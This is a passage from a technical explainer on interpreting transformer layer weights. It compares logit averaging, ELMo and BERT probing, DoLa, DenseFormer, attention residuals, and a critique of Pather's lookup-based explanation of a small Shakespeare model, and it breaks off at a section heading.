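Averaging logits divides their sum by the number of layers, which keeps the tokens in the same order but flattens the distribution. If the summed logits of 32 layers give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the averaged logits give it only 0.52.

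Averaging probabilities can also change the top token. Suppose the only candidates are "Paris" and "Rome", and one layer gives "Paris" 0.99 while three others give it 0.2 each. The average for "Paris" is 0.40, so "Rome" is the top token. Adding the logits instead gives "Paris" 0.61, because one very confident layer can outweigh several mildly confident ones. Adding logits can also give a token a higher probability than any single layer does. Three layers that each give "Paris" 0.7 combine to give 0.93, whereas their average is 0.7.

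Adding logits is correct for the layers' separate outputs, but not for readings of the stream at successive depths. Suppose the stream after layer 1 gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and layer 2 adds nothing to the stream. The reading after layer 2 is also 0.9. Adding the logits of the two readings counts layer 1 twice and gives 0.99, while averaging them gives the correct 0.9. The simplest correct rule is to use only the last reading.

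### Learning the weights from a task

Instead of choosing weights by hand, one can train them. ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*, does this with a language model built from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. The model provides three vectors for each word: one from before the recurrent layers and one from each of its two layers. For a given task, ELMo combines these vectors $h_j$ into

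$$h = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j h_j, \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_i e^{a_i}}$$

Peters and colleagues froze the language model and trained the numbers $a_j$ and the overall scale $\gamma$ together with a separate network that performed the task. The softmax ensures that the weights $s_j$ are positive and add up to 1. A penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$, pulls the mix towards a plain average.

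The comparison covers three ways to use the layers on three tasks: question answering (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and identifying who did what to whom (SRL). SNLI is scored by accuracy, and the other two by F1, which balances missed answers against false ones.

| Layers used | SQuAD | SNLI | SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no ELMo) | 80.8 | 88.1 | 81.6 |
| Last layer only | 84.7 | 89.1 | 84.1 |
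| All, near-equal weights | 85.0 | 89.3 | 84.6 |
| All, learned weights | 85.2 | 89.5 | 84.8 |

Letting the weights vary improved each score by only 0.2 over keeping them nearly equal. The exact weights made little difference to performance, so they are weak evidence of where the model stores information. They also depend on the length of each layer's vectors, and Peters and colleagues sometimes got better results by normalising each layer's vector before weighting it.

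The weights also depended on where the mix entered the task's network. At the input, the first recurrent layer got the most weight in every task, and by a wide margin in SQuAD. At the output, the weights were fairly balanced. The language model was the same in both places, so the weights must partly reflect what was useful to the task's network at that point.

Applied to a transformer, the same kind of mix weights states that overlap, so the weights on the states aren't the weights on the outputs. If a mix gives the state after layer $j$ the weight $s_j$, the output of layer $i$ receives the coefficient

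$$c_i = \sum_{j \ge i} s_j$$

Averaging the starting state and the states after layers 1 and 2 gives the embedding a coefficient of 1, layer 1 a coefficient of 2/3 and layer 2 a coefficient of 1/3. When the weights are positive, the coefficient cannot rise with depth. Even if nearly all the weight is on the last state, the last layer's coefficient is no larger than those of earlier layers.

### Does BERT follow a linguistic pipeline?

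In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used ELMo's mix to study Google's transformer BERT. BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, so its layers don't build a next-token prediction. Older language software often labelled parts of speech first, then found grammatical structure, then worked out meaning. Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

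They chose eight labelling tasks, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For each task, they froze BERT and trained a small classifier on a softmax-weighted mix of its 25 states, from the embeddings (state 0) to the output of layer 24. They summarised the weights by their centre of gravity, which is the average layer number:

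$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{24} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Their second measure used performance instead of weights. They trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more state than the last, and recorded the gain in score $\Delta_\ell$ when layer $\ell$ became available. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by those gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{24} \Delta_\ell}$$

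Tenney and colleagues found the same order on both measures: parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. But for many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They suggest that the model uses shallow cues to resolve easy cases in early layers, and note that the highest weights tend to fall at or just after the last layers that still improve the score.

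Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested the order instead of judging it by eye. They correlated summaries of these results with the tasks' places in the supposed pipeline. The *p* value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship.

| Summary of the BERT results | Correlation with pipeline order | *p* |
|---|---|---|
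| Centre of gravity of the weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer from the gains | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains in few layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

Taken alone, the expected layer appears to support the pipeline strongly, while the centre of gravity gives it hardly any support. The third row suggests why. Every task had its largest gain in one of the first four layers, and six of the eight had it in layer 1. The expected layer therefore depends heavily on how much of the gain is spread over the remaining layers. If the gain were equal at every layer, the expected layer would be 12.5. A task can have a higher expected layer because its gains are more spread out, even if BERT doesn't perform it later.

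An average can also point to a layer where a classifier gains nothing. If it gains 20 points at layer 1, 5 at layer 2 and 5 at layer 20, the expected layer is 4.3. The centre of gravity has the same problem, because it is 12 both when all 25 states have equal weight and when layer 12 has all the weight. Tenney and colleagues found the weights were close to equal for two of the meaning-related tasks.

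Niu and colleagues also call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, because the numbers only give an order. This seems too strict, since an average position can usefully describe a task concentrated in a few layers. Their own correlations similarly treat the steps between places in the pipeline as equal. The spread of the weights and gains is a more serious problem for averaging.

Their weak correlation (0.319) doesn't refute the pipeline either, because with only eight tasks it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.84. The eight also include tasks that Tenney and colleagues left out of their stated order. Niu and colleagues reasonably call the evidence inconclusive. They point out that the data would fit equally well if BERT held all these kinds of information in parallel throughout its layers, with meaning more evenly spread.

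They then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns separate layer weights for each sentence. They tested it on a 12-layer BERT with ten other tasks, training each probe from 20 random starting points. Tasks about surface features, such as sentence length, relied on lower layers, but grammar and meaning tasks relied on nearly the same layers. The rank correlation between the order of the tasks by layer and the expected order was 0.503 for all the tasks, but only 0.134 without the surface ones.

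The layer with the highest weight often changed between sentences and between starting points. In a task of spotting swapped words, the standard deviation of that layer's position across sentences was 2.16 layers for one starting point and 0.78 for another. BERT was the same in both runs, so the difference came from training the probe.

Other experiments give the pipeline mixed support. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, though it looked less neat on closer inspection. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed linguistic information from a layer and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. When the words were visible in the input, removing part-of-speech information hurt predictions most at layer 11, even though a classifier could extract that information from any layer with over 80% accuracy. This fits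 poorly with a pipeline that puts parts of speech first. It also shows why one shouldn't treat a probe's weights as a measure of what the model uses, and Tenney and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own method.

### Subtracting an earlier layer

Softmax weights are always positive, so a mix like ELMo's can't subtract a state. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, does exactly that. Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make language models state fewer falsehoods. It decodes the stream after an earlier layer $k$ with the model's own unembedding, as the logit lens does, and gives each token the score

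$$s_v = \log p_v^{(L)} - \log p_v^{(k)}$$

where $p^{(L)}$ is the model's final distribution. A softmax then turns the scores into new probabilities. For each new token, DoLa picks layer $k$ from a set of candidates by finding the one whose distribution differs most from the final one. The idea is that an answer which gains probability in the later layers is more likely to draw on factual knowledge than one that was already likely earlier.

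Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is". The early reading gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.1, while the final distribution gives them 0.5 and 0.4. "Sydney" still leads, but its probability has fallen to 0.83 times its early value, while the probability of "Canberra" has quadrupled. DoLa therefore ranks "Canberra" first and gives it 83% of the probability the two share.

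An absurd token could win in the same way. If "purple" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its probability has grown tenfold, and it outscores both cities. To prevent this, DoLa considers only tokens whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, typically a tenth. The threshold here is 0.05, which rules out "purple".

DoLa gives the last state a weight of 1 and the earlier state a weight of −1. Converting these into weights on the separate outputs gives a different picture. A log-probability differs from a logit only by a constant shared by all tokens, so the score is equivalent to

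$$\frac{x_L \cdot u_v}{\sigma_L} - \frac{x_k \cdot u_v}{\sigma_k}$$

Outputs written after layer $k$ appear only in the first term, with coefficient $1/\sigma_L$. The embedding and the outputs up to layer $k$ appear in both terms, so their coefficient is $1/\sigma_L - 1/\sigma_k$. The stream usually grows with depth, which makes this coefficient negative, so DoLa reverses the sign of the early layers' contributions. For example, if $\sigma_k$ is 5 and $\sigma_L$ is 10, the later outputs get 0.1 and the earlier ones get −0.1. If the two scales were equal, the first $k$ layers' contributions would cancel.

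Chuang and colleagues reported that DoLa raised the scores of LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This is evidence that the change between layers can help identify true answers, but not that the early layers worked against the model's original predictions. DoLa changes which token is chosen after the layers have run, so its weights describe a new decoding rule and can't explain what the unmodified model would have chosen.

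### Models that learn to weight their own layers

Some newer architectures make layer weights part of the model. In DenseFormer, which Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DenseFormer*, each layer is followed by a weighted sum of its output state and all earlier ones:

$$Y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{i,j} X_j$$

Here $X_0$ is the embedding, $X_j$ is the full state that layer $j$ produces, and $Y_i$ is the input to the next layer. Training starts with a weight of 1 on the current state and 0 on all the others, so the model begins as a standard transformer. The weights can become negative, and once training ends they are the same for every prompt. A 48-layer model has only 1,224 of them.

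On web text, a 48-layer DenseFormer reached a perplexity of 17.84, compared with 18.61 for a standard model of the same depth. It nearly matched a standard 72-layer model, which reached 17.82. When Pagliardini and colleagues added only one weighted sum, after the last layer, it lowered perplexity only to 18.33, about a third of the full improvement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing the inputs to the intermediate layers, which applying weights to recorded outputs can't do.

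The learned weights followed a similar pattern across random starting points and in both 48- and 72-layer models. The current state and the ones just before it received high weights. The embedding received positive weights in early layers and negative ones in late layers. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that the model uses the current token at first and later removes its influence to make room for the next token. In support of this, the combined state stayed similar to the embedding through the early layers and became much less similar towards the end.

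This consistency makes DenseFormer's weights more informative than a probe's weights that change with the starting point. But they still can't be read directly as each layer's importance, because they multiply whole states. Suppose $X_1 = X_0 + \delta_1$, and the model gives $X_0$ a weight of −0.2 and $X_1$ a weight of 1. The result is

$$-0.2\,X_0 + (X_0 + \delta_1) = 0.8\,X_0 + \delta_1$$

The embedding has a negative weight, but it still enters the sum with a positive coefficient.

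Small weights can matter too. Pagliardini and colleagues set the smallest weights in a trained model to zero, and perplexity rose sharply once they removed more than 15% of the weights. Part of this rise may occur because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs, as with any ablation. Even so, a ranking that kept only the large weights would omit connections that the trained model relies on.

### From fixed weights to attention over depth

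*DAGFormer* (2026) traces how later designs made the weights more flexible. LAuReL (2025) also learns fixed weights, while MUDDFormer (2025) computes new ones at every token position, with separate sets for different parts of the next layer's input. The 2026 hyper-connections variant mHC constrains the matrices that mix the parallel streams so that every row and column sums to 1.

Attention Residuals, which the Kimi team introduced in 2026, apply attention across layers instead of across tokens. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, describes the calculation. Let $o_0$ be the embedding and $o_i$ the output of the $i$-th sublayer, counting attention and FFNs separately. Before each sublayer, and once more before the unembedding, the model computes

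$$h = \sum_i \alpha_i o_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \text{softmax}_i\bigl(q \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(o_i)\bigr)$$

The vector $q$ is learned separately for each of these places and is the same for every prompt. The weights still differ from token to token because they also depend on the outputs. Since the weights multiply separate outputs, they avoid DenseFormer's problem of overlapping states. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) similarly favours the changes between layers over the running total, on the grounds that the changes carry more distinctive factual information.

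For this design, the direct contribution of one output to the logit of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\alpha_i\,(o_i \cdot u_v)}{\sigma}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight in the final sum, just before the unembedding. A weight of 0.4 on an output that scores 1 for "Paris" contributes half as much as a weight of 0.1 on an output that scores 8. The normalisation inside the softmax prevents long outputs from getting high weights merely because they are long, but the model still multiplies each weight by the output at its full length. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a learned scale can even bring differences in length back into the calculation of the weights.

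Large models often use a version that uses fewer resources by adding the outputs of neighbouring layers into blocks and giving each block one weight. AliceAI-Foundation-80B puts four layers in a block. Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks, so about a dozen layers share a weight once their block is complete. The weights in the final sum can't be used to rank the layers within a completed block.

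A layer may also have many weights, because each later sublayer computes its own. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) shows this in a model with 10 billion parameters and four parallel streams. Attention sublayers drew on a broad range of depths, including the embedding and early blocks. After the first block, the inputs to the FFNs drew heavily on the embedding in two streams but only lightly in the other two. Averaging these weights into one number per layer would hide most of the learned differences.

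Su's experiments give another reason for caution, because they suggest that the spread of the weights depends heavily on how the architecture computes them. Su trained 24-layer models with half a billion parameters and measured how many sources each weighted sum effectively used. The measure is the exponential of the weights' entropy, which equals 1 if a single source gets all the weight and $n$ if $n$ sources share it equally. In the standard version, the final sum effectively used 19.0 of its 49 sources. When Su computed the weights from only 64 of each output's 1,024 coordinates, the number rose to 36.9. The two models' losses on held-out text differed by less than 0.015, so they predicted about equally well despite distributing their weights very differently. These results come from small models in one preprint.

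Unlike a probe's weights, learned depth weights are part of the model's computation. They show how strongly the model weights a layer's output at each point, but determining the output's effect there requires the same measurements as in a standard transformer. A layer with a weight close to zero in the final sum makes almost no direct contribution, but removing it could still change the prediction if other layers weight its output heavily before the final sum.

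## A worked case with hand-chosen layer weights

In *Beyond Self-Attention* (2024), Shyam Pather tried to explain a small transformer's predictions by giving each of its six layers a weight. The model has about 10.8 million parameters, 66% of them in the feed-forward networks, and its residual stream has 384 entries. Its vocabulary consists of 65 single-character tokens. Pather trained it on 40,000 lines of Shakespeare's plays, using code from a tutorial by Andrej Karpathy.

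Pather proposes an explanation of how a transformer gets from the results of attention to a prediction. In this proposal, each layer links the prompt to a class of strings in the training text, and the layer's FFN output represents the characters that tend to follow those strings. The model's prediction is then a weighted sum of these outputs. Geva and colleagues had described single neurons as entries in a lookup table, and Pather treats the whole FFN output similarly.

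To test the idea, Pather wrote a program that performs the lookup explicitly and compared its output with the model's.

### From a prompt to a list of strings

The training text has 1,115,394 characters and contains 858,923 different strings of ten characters. Pather ran all of these strings through the model and recorded each layer's FFN output at the last position. Given a ten-character prompt, the program compares the prompt's FFN output at a layer with the recorded outputs from the same layer. It keeps every string whose output has a cosine similarity above a threshold, then counts the characters that follow those strings in the text.

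For the prompt "And only l", a threshold of 0.95 at layer 1 gives 94 strings, all ending in "y l", including "hat only l", "nobility l" and "at Henry l". The characters that follow these strings have nearly the same distribution as the model's prediction (second and third columns of the table). The other columns give the results of changing the threshold and of combining all six layers. The Hellinger distances for the looser and stricter thresholds are calculated from the rounded probabilities.

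| Next character | Model | Layer 1, 0.95 | Layer 1, 0.90 | Layer 1, stricter than 0.95 | All six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.437 | 0.389 | 0.251 | 0.250 | 0.363 |
| o | 0.204 | 0.250 | 0.584 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| a | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.213 |
| e | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.066 | 0.222 | 0.147 |
| Distance from model | | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raises the number of strings from 94 to 612 and puts "o" ahead of "i". Making the threshold stricter also increased the distance, although Pather had expected closer matches to give better results. A stricter threshold may exclude strings that the estimate needs. Pather therefore tuned the threshold for each layer by trial and error.

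Layer 1 is much less useful for the prompt "hing tremb". The model gives "l" a probability of 0.999, as in "tremble". At layer 1, the program finds 57 matching strings, followed by "e" in 54% of cases, "l" in 34% and "r" in 11%. The "e" presumably comes from words like "remember", which share the letters "emb". The distance from the model's prediction is 0.63. With all six layers, the program gives "l" a probability of 0.997, and the distance falls to 0.02.

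### Weights on raw counts

The program combines the layers by multiplying each layer's counts by a weight, adding them up and dividing by the total. Write $C_l(v)$ for the number of times character $v$ follows the strings matched at layer $l$, and $w_l$ for the layer's weight. The explanation gives $v$ the probability

$$Q(v) = \frac{\sum_l w_l\, C_l(v)}{\sum_l w_l\, N_l}, \qquad N_l = \sum_v C_l(v)$$

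where $N_l$ is the total number of characters counted at layer $l$. Pather chose the weights by hand as well. A version that learned them by training did no better.

Since the program never converts a layer's counts into probabilities before weighting them, a layer with more matches has more influence. Its actual share of the result is

$$s_l = \frac{w_l N_l}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The table works this out for "And only l", on the assumption that each matching string occurs once in the text.

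| Layer | Threshold | Matching strings | Weight | Weighted count | Share | Share with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 94 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 47 | 0.01 | 0.47 | under 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70 | 0.1 | 7 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 108 | 1.5 | 162 | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 175 | 6 | 1,050 | 84.5% | 6.4% |
| 6 | 0.89 | 2,237 | 0.01 | 22.37 | 1.8% | 81.9% |

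Layer 5 supplies about 84% of the weighted total and layer 6 about 2%. With equal weights, layer 6 would supply 82% because it has so many matches. Its weight is tiny partly to offset that large count. Even with a weight of 1, layer 6 would add 2,237 to the total, more than twice what layer 5 adds.

Some of layer 1's 94 strings must occur more than once, although the calculation assumes that each occurs once, because the layer's fractions imply at least 108 counted characters. These repeats hardly affect the shares. A ten-character string occurs 1.3 times in the text on average. Layer 6's strings would have to occur about 47 times each, and layer 5's only once, for the two layers to contribute equally.

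The same weights produce a different mix of layers on every prompt. Layer 4 outweighs layer 5 whenever it has more than four times as many counted characters. If a prompt had 100 at layer 4 and 10 at layer 5, the weighted counts would be 150 and 60. Layer 6 would need more than 600 times as many characters as layer 5 to outweigh it.

The thresholds also affect the shares. Lowering layer 1's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 gives 6.5 times as many matching strings for "And only l", which has about the same effect on the layer's share as multiplying its weight by 6.5. A layer's weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its threshold and how many strings match.

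In the "hing tremb" example, the weights strongly suppress layer 1. Its 57 matches together add only about 0.6 to the weighted total, whereas a single match at layer 5 adds 6. The prediction improves because the other layers' counts almost entirely replace layer 1's.

"And only l", by contrast, provides little evidence about the right weights. Layer 1's counts alone come within 0.07 of the model's prediction, and the weighted sum, which nearly ignores layer 1, comes about as close. When several layers' matches have similar continuations, very different weights can produce almost the same prediction.

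### How close is a distance of 0.17?

Pather ran the program on 20,000 ten-character prompts chosen at random from the training text. The mean Hellinger distance between the program's predictions and the model's was 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The distances ranged from 0.0013, which is almost perfect, to 0.9994, which is almost completely wrong.

To judge whether 0.17 is small, Pather trained the same architecture three more times from different random starting points and stopped each run at about the same loss. On the same prompts, the new models' predictions differed from the original's by about 0.11 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Pather regards differences of this size as noise, since the four models perform about equally well, and notes that 0.17 is within one standard deviation of 0.11.

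However, the standard deviation measures how much the distance varies between prompts, not how uncertain the average is. With 20,000 prompts, the sampling error in each average should be about 0.001, so the program's predictions are clearly further from the original model's than a retrained model's are, by nearly 60% on average. The comparison with retrained models is still useful because it shows that even a distance of 0.11 doesn't necessarily mean that one model predicts better than another.

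The prompts also limit what the average can show. The model can use up to 256 characters of context, but each prompt had only ten. With so little context, a lookup that works mostly from spelling can predict fairly well. Pather says the results held for shorter and longer strings, but the average of 0.17 comes from ten-character prompts alone.

Every prompt also came from the text that the program searches. The 94 matches for "And only l" include the prompt itself, so the program counts the character that follows it in the play. The results therefore don't show whether the weights and thresholds would work as well on held-out data.

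Even a perfect match would not show that the model works like the program. Pather acknowledges that the two "might just represent two different ways of computing the same result". One reason to take this possibility seriously is that training pushes the model's predictions towards the characters that follow similar strings in the text. Two strings with nearly the same FFN output at layer 5 will often get similar predictions, because only one layer remains. Counting what follows such strings should then come close to the model's prediction, whatever the FFN output represents.

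The formula also averages probabilities, whereas the model adds logits, so their results would generally differ even if each layer's counts matched its FFN's output.

### Do the outputs point towards the right characters?

Pather looked for more direct evidence that an FFN's output represents the characters that follow the matching strings. If it does, adding the output to the residual stream should move the stream towards vectors that make the model predict those characters.

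To find such vectors for the character "a", Pather started with a random vector of 384 numbers and fed it straight into the final normalisation and the unembedding. An optimiser then adjusted the vector, with the model's weights frozen, until "a" had a probability close to 1. Repeating this from other starting points gave 100 vectors for "a". Pather then used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to get the single direction that best summarises the 100. A vector in that direction also gives "a" a probability near 1. The same procedure worked for the other characters.

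The next step was to rank all 65 characters by the cosine similarity between their directions and an FFN's output. For the prompt "med me Aut", the strings matched at layer 6 are most often followed by "o", and next most often by "h". These two characters also had the highest similarities to the FFN output at that layer, at 0.51 and 0.41. The next highest was "i", at 0.27.

Pather ran a pass-or-fail test on the full set of prompts. For each prompt, the program lists the most likely next characters, based on the strings matched at one layer, until they cover at least 90% of the probability. The prompt passes if all the listed characters are among the 32 with the highest similarities. At layer 6, 81.78% of prompts passed, compared with about 21% in a simulation with random similarities.

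This test is lenient because a character can pass in 32nd place out of 65, and the order of the characters makes no difference. By chance, a prompt with one listed character would pass about half the time, and a prompt with two about a quarter of the time. But the simulated pass rate varies only from 16% to 21% between layers, so that variation cannot account for the much larger differences in the real results. Pather calls the evidence supportive but not conclusive, which seems fair.

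Pather also discovered by accident that the final directions work better at earlier layers than directions found for those layers. At layer 5, 68.26% of prompts passed with the final directions and 50.71% with the layer's own. At layer 4, the figures were 58.15% and 38.80%. This may mean that the layers write in roughly the coordinates that the unembedding uses, as Shone and Dunlap's experiments on much larger models might also suggest. But Pather suggests the reason could also be that a single direction summarises a character's vectors less well at earlier layers, where more nonlinear steps remain before the output.

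### Leaving out one output at a time

The program ignores the attention outputs. Pather justifies this partly by summing the vectors that the layers write. Dropping the attention outputs from the final sum makes the resulting vector shorter but leaves its direction roughly the same, and the final normalisation removes most of the difference in length. The FFN outputs in this sum still come from a normal run, so they include information that attention had already gathered.

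Pather also zero-ablated each layer's FFN output and, in separate runs, its attention output. Removing layer 1's FFN output moved the prediction by a Hellinger distance of 0.70, averaged over the 20,000 prompts, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for the other layers. Removing the attention output moved it by 0.11 at layer 1 and by 0.03 to 0.09 at the other layers.

Pather concludes that the FFN output has the larger effect in every layer, but the two tests are not equivalent. When Pather removed a layer's attention output, that layer's FFN had already used it as input and still passed on the result. Removing the FFN output leaves no similar route within the layer. The tests therefore show that the direct path from attention to later layers matters less than the FFN output, but they do not measure everything that attention contributes.

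Removing the whole FFN output of layer 5, the layer with by far the largest weight, changes the model's prediction by an average of 0.14. The program's average error is larger, at 0.17, so its explanation could misrepresent the effect of an entire FFN without this being obvious from the average error.

### Three rankings of the same six layers

The table compares Pather's hand-chosen weights with the results of removing each FFN output and with the share of prompts that passed the alignment test using the final directions at every layer.

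| Layer | Weight | Distance after removing the FFN output | Prompts passing the alignment test | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 49.71% | 16.31% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 52.02% | 17.04% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 57.34% | 18.20% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.13 | 58.15% | 18.37% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.14 | 68.26% | 20.55% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 81.78% | 20.76% |

Layer 5 has the largest weight, removing layer 1's FFN output has the largest effect, and alignment is highest at layer 6. Removing layer 5's FFN output does less damage than removing any other layer's except layer 4's. These results are compatible because each column measures something different.

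A layer's weight reflects how much its matched strings help reproduce the final prediction, given the thresholds and the other layers' counts. Layer 1's matches for "hing tremb" share a few letters with the prompt but often continue differently, so counting them is misleading. By layer 5, the model has done most of its processing, and strings with similar FFN outputs are probably more alike in the ways that affect the next character. Layer 5's matches can therefore be the most useful for the lookup even if the model could predict well without that layer's FFN output.

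Removing layer 1 from the model measures its total effect, which includes how the five later layers respond. Those responses may partly be reactions to unfamiliar inputs. But removing layer 1's counts from the explanation of "And only l" would change the weighted total by only about 0.1%. The explanation uses the later layers' outputs from a normal run, which still reflect everything layer 1 contributed to them.

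The alignment test measures the direction of an FFN's output but not its length, so an FFN can pass while barely changing the prediction. The test also compares the output with the characters that follow that layer's own matches, which may not be the characters the model finally predicts. Layer 6 can therefore have the highest alignment even if its matches are a poor guide to the final prediction.

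An invented example shows how all three rankings could arise in one model. Suppose the last FFN gives all vowels a small boost after thousands of strings that end in a consonant. Vowels follow most of those strings, so the FFN would usually pass the alignment test. But the strings' continuations would be spread over all the vowels and would not show that the model predicts "i" after one particular prompt, so the layer would need a small weight. Removing the boost would shift the prediction only moderately. The first FFN might record which letters the prompt contains, and the later layers would depend on that record, much as they do on the note about France in the four-layer model.

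The 84% share is the fraction of the evidence in the explanation's weighted count that comes from strings resembling the prompt at layer 5. It does not mean that layer 5 does 84% of the model's work on "And only l".

### Nearest-neighbour language models

Looking up similar contexts can also improve a model's predictions. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built such a system around a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters. They ran the model over its training text and stored a vector for each context, together with the token that came next. Given a new prompt, their system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the prompt's own vector. It gives closer neighbours more weight and adds up the weights for each next token to get a distribution $p_{\text{kNN}}$. The system then mixes this with the model's usual prediction $p_{\text{LM}}$:

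$$p(v) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(v) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v)$$

Here both distributions sum to 1, so a $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives the neighbours a quarter of the mixture on every prompt. In Pather's program, a layer's share depends on the number of matches as well as the layer's weight.

On a standard test of Wikipedia text, the neighbours lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, so they must have supplied useful information that the model's own output lacked. Counting what follows similar contexts therefore predicts text well even when the model's own output differs from the count. This makes the success of Pather's lookup less surprising, and weaker as evidence that the model carries out the same steps.

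The best value of $\lambda$ also depended on the data. It was 0.25 for Wikipedia text, but 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books and could look up other books. It also rose as the collection of stored contexts grew. The trained model stayed the same, so this increase reflects how useful the lookup was.

Khandelwal and colleagues compared several vectors from the last layer for finding neighbours. Perplexity on their validation text was 16.06 with the normalised input to the FFN, 17.01 with the layer's normalised output, and 17.96 without any neighbours. They suggest that the FFN may mainly make the prediction, while attention does more to represent the context.

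Their result suggests checking Pather's interpretation by repeating the lookup with FFN inputs instead of outputs. If inputs worked as well or better, the lookup's success would be weak evidence of what FFNs write. The two studies are not directly comparable, however, because Khandelwal and colleagues tested the last layer's whole output, not just the FFN's part of it.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that the unembedding, like a nearest-neighbour lookup, scores tokens by comparing vectors, but it stores only one vector per token. A nearest-neighbour model stores a vector for every context, so a token that occurs often has many.

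### Rules that count short sequences

An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same recent tokens in its training text. The strings that Pather matched to "And only l" at layer 1 all end in "y l", so an n-gram model that counts what follows "y l" would use some of the same evidence without the transformer's internal vectors. Pather compared the program with retrained models, but not with an n-gram model. Comparing it with one would help show how much the FFN outputs add.

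Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how often rules like this match a transformer's predictions. Each rule uses up to seven recent tokens and can keep a token, ignore it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. For example, after "the tired dog", one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, and another what followed "the", any word, and "dog". For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's.

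The first results come from a model with 160 million parameters, tested on 100 children's stories it had not seen in training. The table shows how often the rule's top token matched the model's.

| Rules available | Same top token |
|---|---|
| One fixed rule, using the longest recent sequence found in the training text | 56.7% |
| Best rule that keeps the last few tokens, up to seven | 65.6% |
| Best rule that keeps some tokens and ignores others | 71.1% |
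| Best rule that can also use wildcards | 78.0% |

Choosing the closest rule with a different distance measure raised the last figure to 79%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Wikipedia text, the rules matched the top token 68% of the time.

Only the first row tests a rule fixed in advance. In the other rows, the choice of rule depends on the model's prediction, so adding rules can improve the closest match but never worsen it. Nguyen acknowledges this limit and calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation. An explanation would also require knowing why a particular rule applies to a prompt, which would make it possible to predict the model's output from the rule.

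Pather's program is stricter in that it uses the same thresholds and weights for every prompt. But it needs the model's own FFN outputs to find the matching strings, so the model's computation has already largely determined which parts of the prompt matter. Nguyen's rules use only the prompt and the training text, but they leave the choice between rules unexplained.

Nguyen also found that n-gram rules fit best where models from different training runs agreed. Pather's three retrained models would allow a similar test. If the lookup captures regular patterns in the text, it should come closest to the original model on prompts where all four models make similar predictions. A single average over 20,000 prompts cannot show whether this happens.

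A good fit also does not show whether a transformer uses n-gram statistics internally. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) notes that earlier work proved transformers can represent any n-gram model, but that this does not mean they use such statistics in practice. Transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary next-token probabilities less well than count-based methods did.

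Pather does not know whether the results apply beyond this one small model. Nguyen found some evidence in larger models that short token patterns can describe many predictions, but did not test Pather's layer weights. Nguyen also expects simple n-gram rules to fall well short on tasks such as writing a long rhyming poem about mathematics. Storage alone would not necessarily prevent a larger test of Pather's method, since Khandelwal and colleagues compressed their vectors and searched about three billion stored contexts. But they stored vectors from only one layer, and Pather's method would need a separate collection for every layer it weights.

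## When layer weights overfit the explanation

Someone who picks layer weights to match a model's predictions can get a good match for reasons that have little to do with the model. They may have tuned the weights on the prompts they test on. The text behind the explanation may contain the answers to those prompts. Very different weights may fit equally well. Even weights that avoid these problems may describe a process that the model doesn't use.

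Pather's explanation of the small Shakespeare model is a good test case for each of these failures because *Beyond Self-Attention* gives enough detail to estimate how serious some of them are.

### Tuning on the test prompts

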